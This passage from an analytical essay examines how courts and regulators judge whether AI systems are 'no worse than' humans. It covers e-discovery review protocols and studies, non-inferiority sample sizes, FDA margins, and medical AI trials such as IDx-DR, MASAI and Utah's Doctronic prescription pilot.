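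Cerebras and its opponent agreed to these terms, so the order doesn't contradict *Schulte*. It does show that some producing parties can accept disclosing nearly everything the LinkedIn plaintiffs asked for. The order also sets an absolute standard, but the standard is weaker than it may seem because the limit is much less demanding when responsive documents are rare. In the example above, with 20,000 responsive documents in the production, an elusion rate of 3% gave 78% recall. If the software had selected 2,000 responsive documents, the same rate would mean about 6,070 missed documents and only 25% recall.

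ACEDS advises parties to ask for disclosure when they negotiate the protocol, because a judge won't give it to them later. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) offers similar advice. This advice is good for a party with something to trade. A company suing another company usually has files of its own to search, so both sides may want the same protection, but an individual suing an employer has few documents and much less leverage.

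A requesting party may get more from a judge at the start of a case than it could by agreement. In March 2025, the *ESI and Deposition Protocol for Andersen v Stability AI* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, settled a dispute over how detailed the protocol should be. The court preferred a detailed one, similar to the plaintiffs' proposal, though its ruling was about detail in general and not specifically about error rates for AI.

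Academic critics doubted the courts' approach well before generative AI. Dana Remus argued in *The Uncertain Promise of Predictive Coding* (2014) that lawyers and judges had embraced the software before the evidence justified vendors' claims, and that the profession risked handing its judgment to those vendors. Seth Endo argued in *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice* (2018) that a requesting party loses some of its ability to take part in its own case if it can't understand or question how the other side's software works, and that accuracy alone doesn't make up for this. Reliable recall figures would partly answer Remus, but Endo's argument implies that the requesting party should also be able to contest the choices behind those figures.

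### When AI supports evidence at trial

The burden is different when a party wants a court to rely on work done by software. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, a pollution case in Connecticut, the plaintiff's expert was Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. Her team used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which she called "a sieve", to filter documents for her. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Judge Vernon Oliver upheld an order to disclose the team's prompts.

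Much like aiR, the software selected which documents a person would see. But Judge Oliver held that the prompts were part of the basis for Oreskes's opinions, and Rule 26 requires a party to disclose that basis with the expert's report. The party must do so even if the other side hasn't found a document that the software missed.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would also require proof of reliability. It would apply when a party offers machine output without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a human witness would have to satisfy Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* gives the text, which exempts "simple scientific instruments". Stone explains in *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* that the party offering the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient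 facts or data, that reliable methods produced it, and that the software applied those methods reliably to the facts of the case. The aim is to stop parties from avoiding the test for experts by submitting a machine's conclusions directly.

The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two public hearings and more than 70 written comments. The American Association for Justice thought the rule too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, and the American Bar Association called it redundant. The advisory committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and in June the Standing Committee, which oversees changes to the federal rules, sent it back for further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the advisory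 committee planned a small conference on the draft for the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

Rule 707 probably wouldn't change *Schulte* even if it took effect. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* had argued that predictive coding should meet Rule 702 and the standard in *Daubert*, the Supreme Court's 1993 decision on scientific evidence. Peck answered that those rules control what a jury may hear. Whether an email is admissible depends on the email, not on how someone found it. He added that the rules would apply if MSL offered the results of its search as evidence.

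This reasoning is convincing for the emails a party produces, but nobody offers the rejected ones in evidence, so the rules of evidence don't apply to the decision to leave them out. Suppose LinkedIn told a jury that its software had searched the company's files and found no record of a certain agreement. On Peck's reasoning, LinkedIn would have to show that the search was reliable. But if LinkedIn just didn't produce the agreement, the plaintiffs would have to show that something was missing.

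## What would it take to prove that a system is no worse than human reviewers?

Courts have seldom made a party prove that its software is no worse than human reviewers, so lawyers have had little reason to work out what a proof would require. The main requirement is an expert's time, because the expert has to read enough documents to find many responsive ones, and these are usually rare.

### How many documents a proof needs

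Suppose a party expects its software and its human reviewers to have about 75% recall each. It wants to show that the software is not worse by more than 5 percentage points. It accepts a 2.5% risk of passing software that is really 5 points worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing software that is just as good as the people. If it tests the two methods on separate random samples, each sample must contain this many responsive documents:

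n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² = 1,176

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and reflect the 2.5% risk and the 80% chance. The second bracket adds the sampling variation in the two recall estimates. Because the formula squares the margin, small margins require many more documents. A 10-point margin takes 294 responsive documents per method, while a 2-point margin takes 7,350. Software with higher recall than people can pass with a smaller sample. If its recall is 80% and theirs is 75%, about 270 responsive documents per method are enough for the 5-point margin.

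The party doesn't yet know which documents are responsive, so it has to draw documents at random until the expert has found 1,176 responsive ones. That means drawing about 11,760 documents per method at 10% prevalence, and about 117,600 at 1%. At the $5 a document that MSL expected to pay for ordinary review in *Da Silva Moore*, one sample of 117,600 would cost $588,000. The sample of 2,399 in that case would have contained about 24 responsive documents at 1% prevalence.

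A party can save money by testing both methods on the same documents, because it then needs one sample instead of two. The result depends on the responsive documents that one method finds and the other misses. If both methods have 75% recall and their misses are unrelated, 37.5% of the responsive documents fall into that group, and the single sample still needs 1,176 responsive documents. If the correlation between misses is 0.2, as it was for the two new teams in the Verizon study, the sample needs about 940. At a correlation of 0.8, it needs only about 235. The required sample is therefore smallest when the software makes the same mistakes as people and largest when their mistakes differ, which is also when equal recall is least reassuring.

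Stratified sampling, which divides the documents into groups and samples some more heavily than others, can save far more of the expert's time. Suppose the software and a team of first-pass reviewers both code the same 117,600 documents, each with 75% recall and 50% precision, and their mistakes are unrelated. Between them, they will select about 2,860 documents, and the expert can concentrate on those. A responsive document that both methods reject lowers both recall figures equally, so it can't change which method has higher recall. Leaving such documents out makes any gap look slightly larger than it is, which keeps the test conservative. The first-pass reviewers still have to read all 117,600 documents, since their work is the human baseline.

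This shortcut works only for a relative standard. To estimate absolute recall, the expert must also look for responsive documents among the many that both methods rejected.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

In a group of antitrust suits over chickens raised for meat, a federal court in Illinois applied the same test to people and software. The order, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018), also carries Grossman's name, because she was the special master helping the court to manage discovery. Once a party believed it had found substantially all the responsive documents, it had to draw 3,000 documents from these groups:

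| Group | Sample after TAR | Sample after manual review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Documents the review identified as responsive | 500 | 500 |
| Documents a person coded as non-responsive | 500 | 2,500 |
| Documents the software excluded, which nobody read | 2,000 | n/a |

The party then mixed the samples together, and a lawyer who knew the case coded all 3,000 documents without seeing which group each came from or how anyone had coded it before. But the order allowed this lawyer to have worked on the original review, so the check wasn't necessarily independent of the people who produced the results.

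Blinding matters because people who know the expected answer tend to find it. Grossman and Cormack compare the usual validation exercises to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from his questioners.

To estimate recall, the party scales up each sample to the size of its group. Suppose a TAR review selected 20,000 documents, human reviewers rejected 30,000 and the software excluded 150,000. The lawyer finds 400, 25 and 40 responsive documents in the three samples.

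- Responsive documents found: 20,000 × 400 ÷ 500 = 16,000
- Responsive documents that people rejected: 30,000 × 25 ÷ 500 = 1,500
- Responsive documents that the software excluded: 150,000 × 40 ÷ 2,000 = 3,000
- Recall: 16,000 ÷ (16,000 + 1,500 + 3,000) = 78%

The recall estimate of 78% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the software had excluded ten times as many documents and recall were still 78%, the lawyer would expect to find only four responsive documents in the last sample, each representing 750 others. The margin of error would be about 11 points. Stratified sampling can't remove this problem, because the responsive documents the software missed are scattered among a very large number of excluded documents.

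The order described recall of around 70% to 80% as "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of" an adequate review. A somewhat lower figure could be acceptable, and a higher one could be inadequate, depending on how many documents the review had missed and whether they were important or only repeated what others contained. The producing party therefore had to give the requesting party the recall estimate, a table of the lawyer's codes, and a copy of every missed responsive document in the sample that wasn't privileged. In the example above, that could be as many as 65 documents. If the two sides couldn't agree that the review was substantially complete, the special master would decide, subject to the court's review.

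The requesting party learned far more here than the plaintiffs did in *Schulte*, and manual review was subject to measurement, which it usually isn't. But the protocol doesn't test whether software is no worse than people, because each party measures only the method it used. It is closer to a flexible absolute standard. It also assumes that the collection was adequate, so the recall estimate excludes anything that keywords had already removed.

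The second group of documents is especially useful because many validations sample only the documents that nobody read, which ACEDS warns can overestimate recall. In the example, a party that trusted its reviewers' codes and sampled only the unread documents would estimate recall at 20,000 ÷ 23,000, or 87%. The true figure, which accounts for the reviewers' mistakes, is 9 points lower.

### Comparing TAR with the same people reading everything

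A more direct test of "no worse than human review" is to compare the recall of technology-assisted review (TAR) with the recall the same reviewers would have achieved by reviewing every document manually. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two ways to do this, both of which build blind judgments into the TAR process.

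Suppose an independent lawyer marks 200 documents in a random sample as responsive. If the reviewers read everything, they would accept 140 of these, so manual review has 70% recall. With TAR, they never see six of those 140, so they accept 134 and recall is 67%. The 3-point gap is more informative than either percentage because it is the recall lost by using the software. The two results differ on only six documents, so the estimate of the gap is fairly precise for so small a sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 5.4 points. If each method were tested on a separate sample of 200 responsive documents, the margin of error for the gap would be about 9 points.

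Cormack and colleagues consider recall estimates valid only if they rest on independent judgments, and useful only for comparing methods. This view favors a relative standard and is hard to reconcile with the 70% to 80% recall range in the Broiler Chicken order. The conflict is reduced because the order does not treat the number as decisive.

The researchers illustrated their approach with a lawsuit over the accounts of a collapsed Irish insurance company. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* reports that the collection held more than 300 million documents, the claim was for about $1 billion, and the team spent around €3 million on testing alone. The team wanted to use Grossman and Cormack's own software and had to show that it was as good as the leading commercial tools, so the baseline for that test was another program rather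 than human reviewers. Harbison and colleagues report that Grossman and Cormack's software did significantly better, although both developers co-wrote the paper.

The reviewers were experienced barristers who worked in pairs from the same briefings. Each also coded a tenth of their partner's documents, and agreement within pairs ranged from 56% to 97%, depending on the category. In one review, barrister A marked 3% of the documents in their 35th batch as relevant, while barrister J marked every document in theirs. The two batches contained different documents but should have been broadly similar, because the software had issued them at about the same stage. J had gradually adopted a much wider idea of relevance.

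Harbison and colleagues also explain why checks at the end of a review can mislead. Reviewers have an incentive to find few relevant documents in a sample of those the software rejected, since each one lowers the reported recall. They may therefore judge the sample more strictly than documents in the main review, consciously or not. Mixing validation documents into the ordinary work helps, because reviewers who can't tell them apart have no reason to treat them differently.

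### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the US law firm Redgrave published a working paper in which generative AI found many more responsive documents than a human team. Robert Keeling and three colleagues tested Relativity aiR, the tool in *Schulte*, on 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid industry records. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that a company had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing drugs.

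*Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks* (Robinson, 2026) describes the two workflows. Ray Mangum, a co-author of the paper, tried 43 versions of the instructions for aiR over about 18 hours, then ran the tool once on the whole collection. The alternative was a managed review, in which an outside company supplies and supervises the reviewers. Twenty-four reviewers from Cimplifi spent about 1,123 hours reading 34,409 documents in an order set by Relativity's older active learning software (RAL). They later read the other 10,595 documents.

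Kevin Reiss, another of the paper's authors, supplied the reference standard by coding 1,000 randomly chosen documents without seeing either result. He considered 73 of them responsive.

| Result in the sample | aiR | Managed review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Documents selected | 224 | 120 |
| Responsive documents found | 64 | 47 |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 87.7% (77.9%–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3%–75.3%) |
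| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 28.6% (22.8%–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4%–48.4%) |
| F1 | 43% | 49% |

The first and last rows follow from the published figures. aiR had clearly higher recall, but the managed review had the higher F1. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, a post on Relativity's website, argues that the extra recall can justify selecting more documents when missing important ones is the greater risk. In the sample, aiR selected 104 more documents than the reviewers did and found 17 more responsive ones, or about six extra documents for each additional responsive one. That ratio is good compared with the 16 or 72 in the Dynamo table. However, if nobody checks aiR's selection before production, more than two-thirds of what the requesting party receives will be irrelevant.

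With only 73 responsive documents, the study could detect a very large difference in recall but not rule out a moderate one. The 23-point gap is too large to blame on sampling error, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 36 points. But to prove that two methods with 75% recall differ by less than 5 points, Reiss would have needed about 1,176 responsive documents if the methods' misses were unrelated. To find that many at this collection's prevalence, he would have had to read about 16,100 documents. With 73 responsive documents, the smallest margin the study had an 80% chance of proving was about 20 points.

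### Cormack and Grossman's reply

Redgrave gave its data to Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, who concluded that aiR was comparable to the managed review but not superior. Robinson names Jeremy Pickens, of the legal services company Elevate, as a third author. Their main objection is that a document counted toward the managed review's result only if a first-pass reviewer accepted it, whereas aiR's selections counted without any human check. They call the first kind of result filtered and the second unfiltered, and compare the tools on each task separately:

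| Who makes the final decision | aiR recall | RAL recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| First-pass reviewers (filtered) | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| The software (unfiltered) | 88% | 97.2% |

When both tools do the same task, aiR's advantage disappears. But neither comparison gives aiR much chance to win. In the filtered comparison, the first-pass reviewers had rejected 26 of Reiss's 73 responsive documents, so no software could exceed 64.4% recall. On a web page about the 2024 paper, Grossman asks whether a comparison was "designed so that either method could fairly win". The filtered comparison was not designed that way for recall, although aiR could have won by saving reviewers' time.

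In the unfiltered comparison, RAL selects the 34,409 documents above its cutoff, or 76% of the collection, while aiR selected about 22%. RAL's precision would be only about 9%. Cormack and Grossman accept that using RAL this way would probably be disproportionate because of the cost of review.

Their better evidence comes from a third program, S-CAL, which they trained on the first-pass reviewers' codes for 2,000 documents. It substantially matched aiR at both of aiR's usable settings and took eight seconds to train and run after document preparation. This strongly challenges the idea that the task needed generative AI. But Cormack and Grossman developed S-CAL themselves, and the comparison still relies on 73 responsive documents. They write that the remaining differences are within the sampling margin of error. With so few documents, that doesn't prove non-inferiority any more than the earlier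 studies did.

One of their results also favors aiR. The headline figures include documents that aiR labeled marginal or couldn't process properly. On the stricter setting, which counts only documents labeled responsive or highly responsive, aiR agreed with Reiss, the expert, more closely than the first-pass human reviewers did. The overlap with Reiss, on the measure Voorhees used, was 0.42 for aiR, 0.36 for S-CAL and 0.32 for the first-pass reviewers, which correspond to F1 scores of about 59%, 53% and 49%.

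Redgrave's original comparison was fair for deciding whether aiR can replace first-pass reviewers, because that choice requires comparing aiR's unfiltered decisions with theirs. It doesn't show that generative AI is better than active learning, although a Redgrave announcement presented it that way under the headline "Redgrave LLP Study Finds Generative AI Outperforms TAR". RAL had placed 71 of the 73 responsive documents above its cutoff, and the reviewers then rejected about a third of those 71. Redgrave's own paper says that the 64% result is "not a property of the algorithm in isolation".

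Even on that question, Cormack and Grossman point out that aiR may have scored well because its instructions reflected an understanding of responsiveness closer to Reiss's than the reviewers' was. Mangum wrote those instructions and Reiss supplied the reference standard, and both worked on the study for Redgrave. Reiss coded blind, but blinding doesn't remove a shared interpretation. An expert from outside the firm who hadn't written either side's instructions would have been a better judge.

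### Two problems with the checking

Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, describes a standard check that greatly overstated the human team's recall. The team sampled the documents that RAL had not shown to its reviewers, and the result suggested that it had found 100% of the responsive material. Reiss's random sample put recall at 64%. The standard check could not detect responsive documents that the reviewers had seen and wrongly rejected. The Broiler Chicken protocol also samples the documents that reviewers rejected. About 3% of those rejected by Cimplifi's reviewers were responsive according to Reiss, so a sample of 2,500 would have contained about 74 responsive documents.

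The second problem concerns Reiss's own judgments. After the blind review, he reread 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR had selected, this time with aiR's explanations. He changed ten to responsive, and Cameron reports that he moved another six to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had found 73 of at least 83 responsive documents on his first reading, or 88%, about the same as aiR's score when measured against his judgments.

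Keeling sees this as evidence that the tool can help an expert. Cameron replies that we can't tell whether Reiss was correcting his mistakes or merely deferring to aiR, since nobody independent judged the disputed documents. Reiss also changed documents to responsive only where aiR had already selected them, so the changes could only improve aiR's score. He didn't see arguments against the 73 documents he had accepted. A fairer test would send disagreements in both directions to a second expert who didn't know whether Reiss or aiR had selected each document.

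### Which humans should be the baseline?

A weak human baseline can make almost any system look good. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with people who checked lawyers' invoices against a client's billing rules. The researchers worked for Onit, which sells software for managing legal spending. They used 50 invoices containing 492 charges and took the consensus of nine experienced invoice reviewers as the reference standard.

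On individual charges, the best model had an F1 of 81% and the worst had 52%. The best human group, lawyers with at least five years' experience, had 43%. All six models would therefore pass a test of being no worse than these people, so the test wouldn't help a buyer much in telling a mediocre model from a good one.

The conditions partly explain the low human scores. The reviewers went through each invoice once and couldn't revise their answers, but the researchers tested and refined the models' prompts to improve accuracy. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers also lacked the background on the case and the client that they would normally have. The human groups included lawyers with little experience of checking invoices, whereas everyone on the reference panel had a lot.

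Comparing individuals with a panel's consensus lowers their scores too. Whitehouse and colleagues describe the panel as highly consistent on individual charges, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83. But alpha rises with the number of judges, and for nine people 0.83 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.35 between pairs. One of the experts might therefore have scored poorly against the other eight. Scoring each panel member against the rest would have tested this and provided an expert baseline.

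In document review, the human baseline is usually first-pass reviewers, an expert, or a team whose work someone checks. First-pass reviewers are a reasonable baseline for a party that would otherwise produce whatever they selected. An expert is a better baseline for a claim that software can replace expert judgment, but the test then needs a second expert to provide the reference standard. Redgrave's study couldn't compare aiR with Reiss because his own first reading was the reference standard, so its recall and precision were perfect by definition.

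The most realistic baseline is often a team whose work is checked, since a careful party would pay for that. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the Redgrave review as a standard first-level review, and says the company adds quality control, validation and expert oversight in real engagements. Cimplifi has a commercial reason to make this point, and Redgrave's paper counts the vendor's quality checks and calibration as part of the 64% result. Checking also doesn't necessarily bring a team closer to one correct answer. In the Irish project, pairs of barristers often agreed with each other more than with the solicitors who checked their work.

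Checking can also take a long time. At the pace of the original review, rereading everything that Cimplifi's reviewers rejected would take about 1,300 hours. A party could instead have someone reread only the documents that aiR selected and the reviewers rejected, which number at most about 8,100 and would take no more than about 270 hours. If the person rereading them agreed with Reiss, the combined team's recall would be about 93%. The recall of aiR alone was roughly 5 points lower, so with a 5-point margin and only 73 responsive documents, aiR would fail the non-inferiority test against a human team that used it to check its work.

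## Does the standard carry over to medicine?

Drug regulators also use a "no worse than" standard, but theirs is much stricter than the one courts applied to document review. They expect a company seeking approval on this basis to set its margin before the trial, justify it, and show that the old drug works. Medical AI has met these conditions unevenly. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening came close to meeting them, while Utah let a company start automating prescription renewals without setting a margin.

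### How the FDA sets a margin

Companies usually prove that a drug works by comparing it with a placebo. If patients already have an effective treatment for a serious illness, giving some of them a placebo would be unethical. The company can instead compare the new drug with the existing treatment and try to show that the new drug isn't much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how in its guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

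Two drugs can perform alike because both work or because neither does. Since 1985, FDA regulations have therefore called for a report on such a trial to explain why the drugs should count as effective. The guidance uses two margins:

- M1 is the old drug's whole benefit over a placebo, which the company estimates cautiously from earlier trials.
- M2 is the largest loss of that benefit that would be clinically acceptable. It can't exceed M1 and is usually smaller.

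The FDA's review of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, shows the method. Earlier trials had found that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 2.1 points, which became M1. A new drug had to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

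The early studies of TAR had no M1 for manual review, but the Verizon data allow a rough estimate. Team A selected 24.2% of the sample, so a random selection of the same size would have included about 24% of the documents the original lawyers had selected. The team found 48.8% of them, so its reviewers' judgment added about 25 points of recall over chance. If it had added nothing, software that matched the team would have been useless. A rule that software must keep half of that benefit would allow its recall to fall about 12 points below the team's.

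The old drug's effect also has to be consistent. In depression, pain and insomnia, well-run trials often fail to distinguish effective drugs from a placebo, so the FDA warns that non-inferiority trials may be uninformative for these conditions. Manual review has a similar problem, because its recall varied widely between topics in the 2011 study.

Careless research makes non-inferiority easier to show. Poor measurement and patients who skip their pills tend to hide differences between two drugs, which causes a trial designed to find a difference to fail but helps a non-inferiority trial succeed.

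Errors in a reference standard can do this too. The flawed reference review in the earlier example found 600 of 1,000 responsive documents and wrongly added 400 others. Suppose people have 80% recall and software has 60%, and each also makes 200 wrong selections, independently of the reference review's mistakes. Measured against the flawed review, recall would be about 49% for people and 37% for the software, so a true gap of 20 points would appear to be 12. With a 15-point margin and a large enough sample, the software would pass.

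### How "no worse" can drift downwards

Statisticians call it "biocreep" when effectiveness gradually declines because each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. Suppose streptokinase saves 2.1 lives per 100 patients, and each new drug may save up to 1.05 fewer than the one before it. Drug B could pass while saving 1.05 lives per 100 patients, and drug C could then pass while saving none.

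The FDA's method limits this drift because M1 has to reflect the comparator's own benefit over a placebo. Drug B saves only 1.05 more lives than a placebo, so if C must keep half of that benefit, it has to save at least 0.53. The benefit still shrinks, but more slowly. A better safeguard is to keep comparing new drugs with the best old one. When similar drugs vary considerably in effect, the guidance suggests comparing the new drug with the most effective one.

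There can be good reasons to accept some loss of efficacy. The biostatistician Fleming (2007) describes new treatments that would offer useful advantages but must still not be "unacceptably worse" in efficacy than the standard treatment. The FDA similarly allows a wider M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects. Even if each such trade is sensible, a series of them can leave patients with a poor drug.

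A legal form of drift has occurred in document review. In *Schulte*, aiR benefited from the acceptance that TAR had gained partly through comparisons with people. If each new tool is accepted because the previous one was, nobody has to go back to the original comparison with people.

### IDx-DR and fixed targets

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. IDx-DR looks for it in photographs of the retina and identifies patients who should see a specialist. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, in April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorized in any specialty. "Autonomous" here means that no doctor reviews the images at the point of care.

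*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. It set targets in advance for sensitivity, the medical name for recall, and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears.

| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8%–91.2% |
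| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3%–92.7% |

Both results exceeded their targets. But the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so a true sensitivity of 82% or 83% would also fit the data. If the whole interval had to clear the target, as it must clear the margin in a non-inferiority trial, only specificity would have passed.

The reference standard came from a specialist reading center in Wisconsin. Certified photographers took wide, three-dimensional images of each retina and a scan of its central part, and the center graded them on an established severity scale. The graders therefore had more information than the software. In discovery, the senior lawyer who supplies the reference standard usually reads the same document as the other reviewers and the software.

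This was an absolute standard, so the software didn't have to match the clinics' own doctors or eye specialists in ordinary practice. That suited the setting, because many people with diabetes don't get screened at all. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* attributes this to too few ophthalmologists, doctors not referring patients and patients not following advice. If patients would otherwise go unexamined, software somewhat worse than a specialist could still prevent blindness. But an absolute target needs a justification just as a margin does, and software with a sensitivity of 87% still misses about one in eight patients with the disease.

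Fixed targets can also prevent drift if each new system is tested against an equally good reference standard. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, tested a later system, AEYE-DS, on more than 1,200 patients and again used a reading center for comparison.

Drift is a greater risk when a company compares a new device mainly with an older one, which US regulators call its predicate. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a successor to IDx-DR that uses a cheaper, handheld camera. The new system takes one image of each eye instead of two, and its images have less contrast and show less of the retina. If regulators accepted a small loss of accuracy in return for a cheaper camera, the next manufacturer could ask for the same allowance. The researchers designed their endpoints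 with FDA input but registered them on March 29, 2023, 26 days after enrollment began.

### MASAI and the cancers that appear later

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce that work without missing more cancers. The software sorted the mammograms into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

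*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results in *The Lancet*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women in equal proportions to the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group.

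The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that are found before the next scheduled appointment. The trial abstract on the website of France's Institut National du Cancer gives a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the rate with AI had to be less than 1.2 times the rate with double reading, allowing for sampling error. The margin amounted to about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened.

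epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports the rates and sensitivities below. The numbers of cancers follow from them.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
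| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is only just below the trial's margin of 1.20, so the trial met its standard. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper end to about 1.21. The result was this close because interval cancers are rare, with only 175 among more than 100,000 women.

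Some publicity overstated the evidence. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The estimate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial showed that AI-supported reading was not worse by 20% or more, but it did not establish whether the method reduces interval cancers.

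The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and specificity was identical in the two groups. But the gain is hard to interpret, because sensitivity rises whether or not the extra cancers found would ever have caused harm. Radiologists using AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra ones would probably have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and screening is meant to find those early. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting those is called overdiagnosis.

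Gommers and colleagues also examined which cancers each method missed. According to epocrates, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers, fewer large ones, and fewer that were not luminal A, a generally less aggressive subtype. The early studies of document review did not sort misses by seriousness.

The human baseline was also stronger than in those studies, since two radiologists reading every scan is a more demanding comparison than a contract lawyer's first pass. But because at least one radiologist still read each mammogram in the AI group, the trial doesn't show that AI could read them alone. The practical benefit was that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, as AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports.

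### Doctronic and agreement with physicians

Doctronic is a health technology company whose AI system interviews patients and decides whether to renew their prescriptions. Utah officials waived rules that would have prevented this, and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. Human checks become lighter as the pilot proceeds:

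| Phase | Patients | Check by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second phase, in which the company will check 10% of cases. The signed agreement requires all of them to be checked.

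In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic promises "clinical equivalency with traditional care pathways". The main test is concordance, meaning how often physicians agree with the system. But the agreement sets neither a minimum concordance rate nor a non-inferiority margin, so nobody can say in advance what result would count as failure.

High agreement can also be easy to achieve. If physicians would approve 95% of renewal requests, a system that approved every request would agree with them 95% of the time but miss every patient whose prescription should stop. The agreement scores in the Verizon study had the same problem. The terms agreed with Utah partly address it by requiring separate concordance rates for approvals and denials. But if 5% of the first 250 patients ought to be refused, Phase 1 will include only about 12 or 13 such cases.

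The physicians aren't blind to the system's decisions when they review them. They need a Utah license but don't have to be independent of Doctronic. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that, in data released by the state, reviewers usually agreed with the system. That is reassuring about obvious mistakes, but a physician who sees a recommendation first may accept one they wouldn't have made on their own.

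The proposal also cites *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, in which Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues compared Doctronic's AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, was a co-author. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI better in 36.1% of them, or about 35 visits. The proposal doesn't include how often they preferred the clinician.

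Treatment plans may align much more often than diagnoses because many minor illnesses need similar care, or because the researchers defined alignment loosely. The study covered urgent care, and deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug is a different task. Deseret News (2026) still listed the company's 99% figure among the key points of its report on the renewal pilot.

### "A standard not currently met"

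On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter to the state, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare reports that the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension.

One criticism of the pilot was that Doctronic could renew prescriptions without seeing a patient's full medical record. It checks a national prescription database, which shows what a pharmacy dispensed but not, for example, recent blood tests. The state considered requiring access to full records but decided against it, partly because the rule would hold the AI to "a standard not currently met by several conventional channels" (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Pharmacists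 in most states can give emergency refills using dispensing records alone, and busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review.

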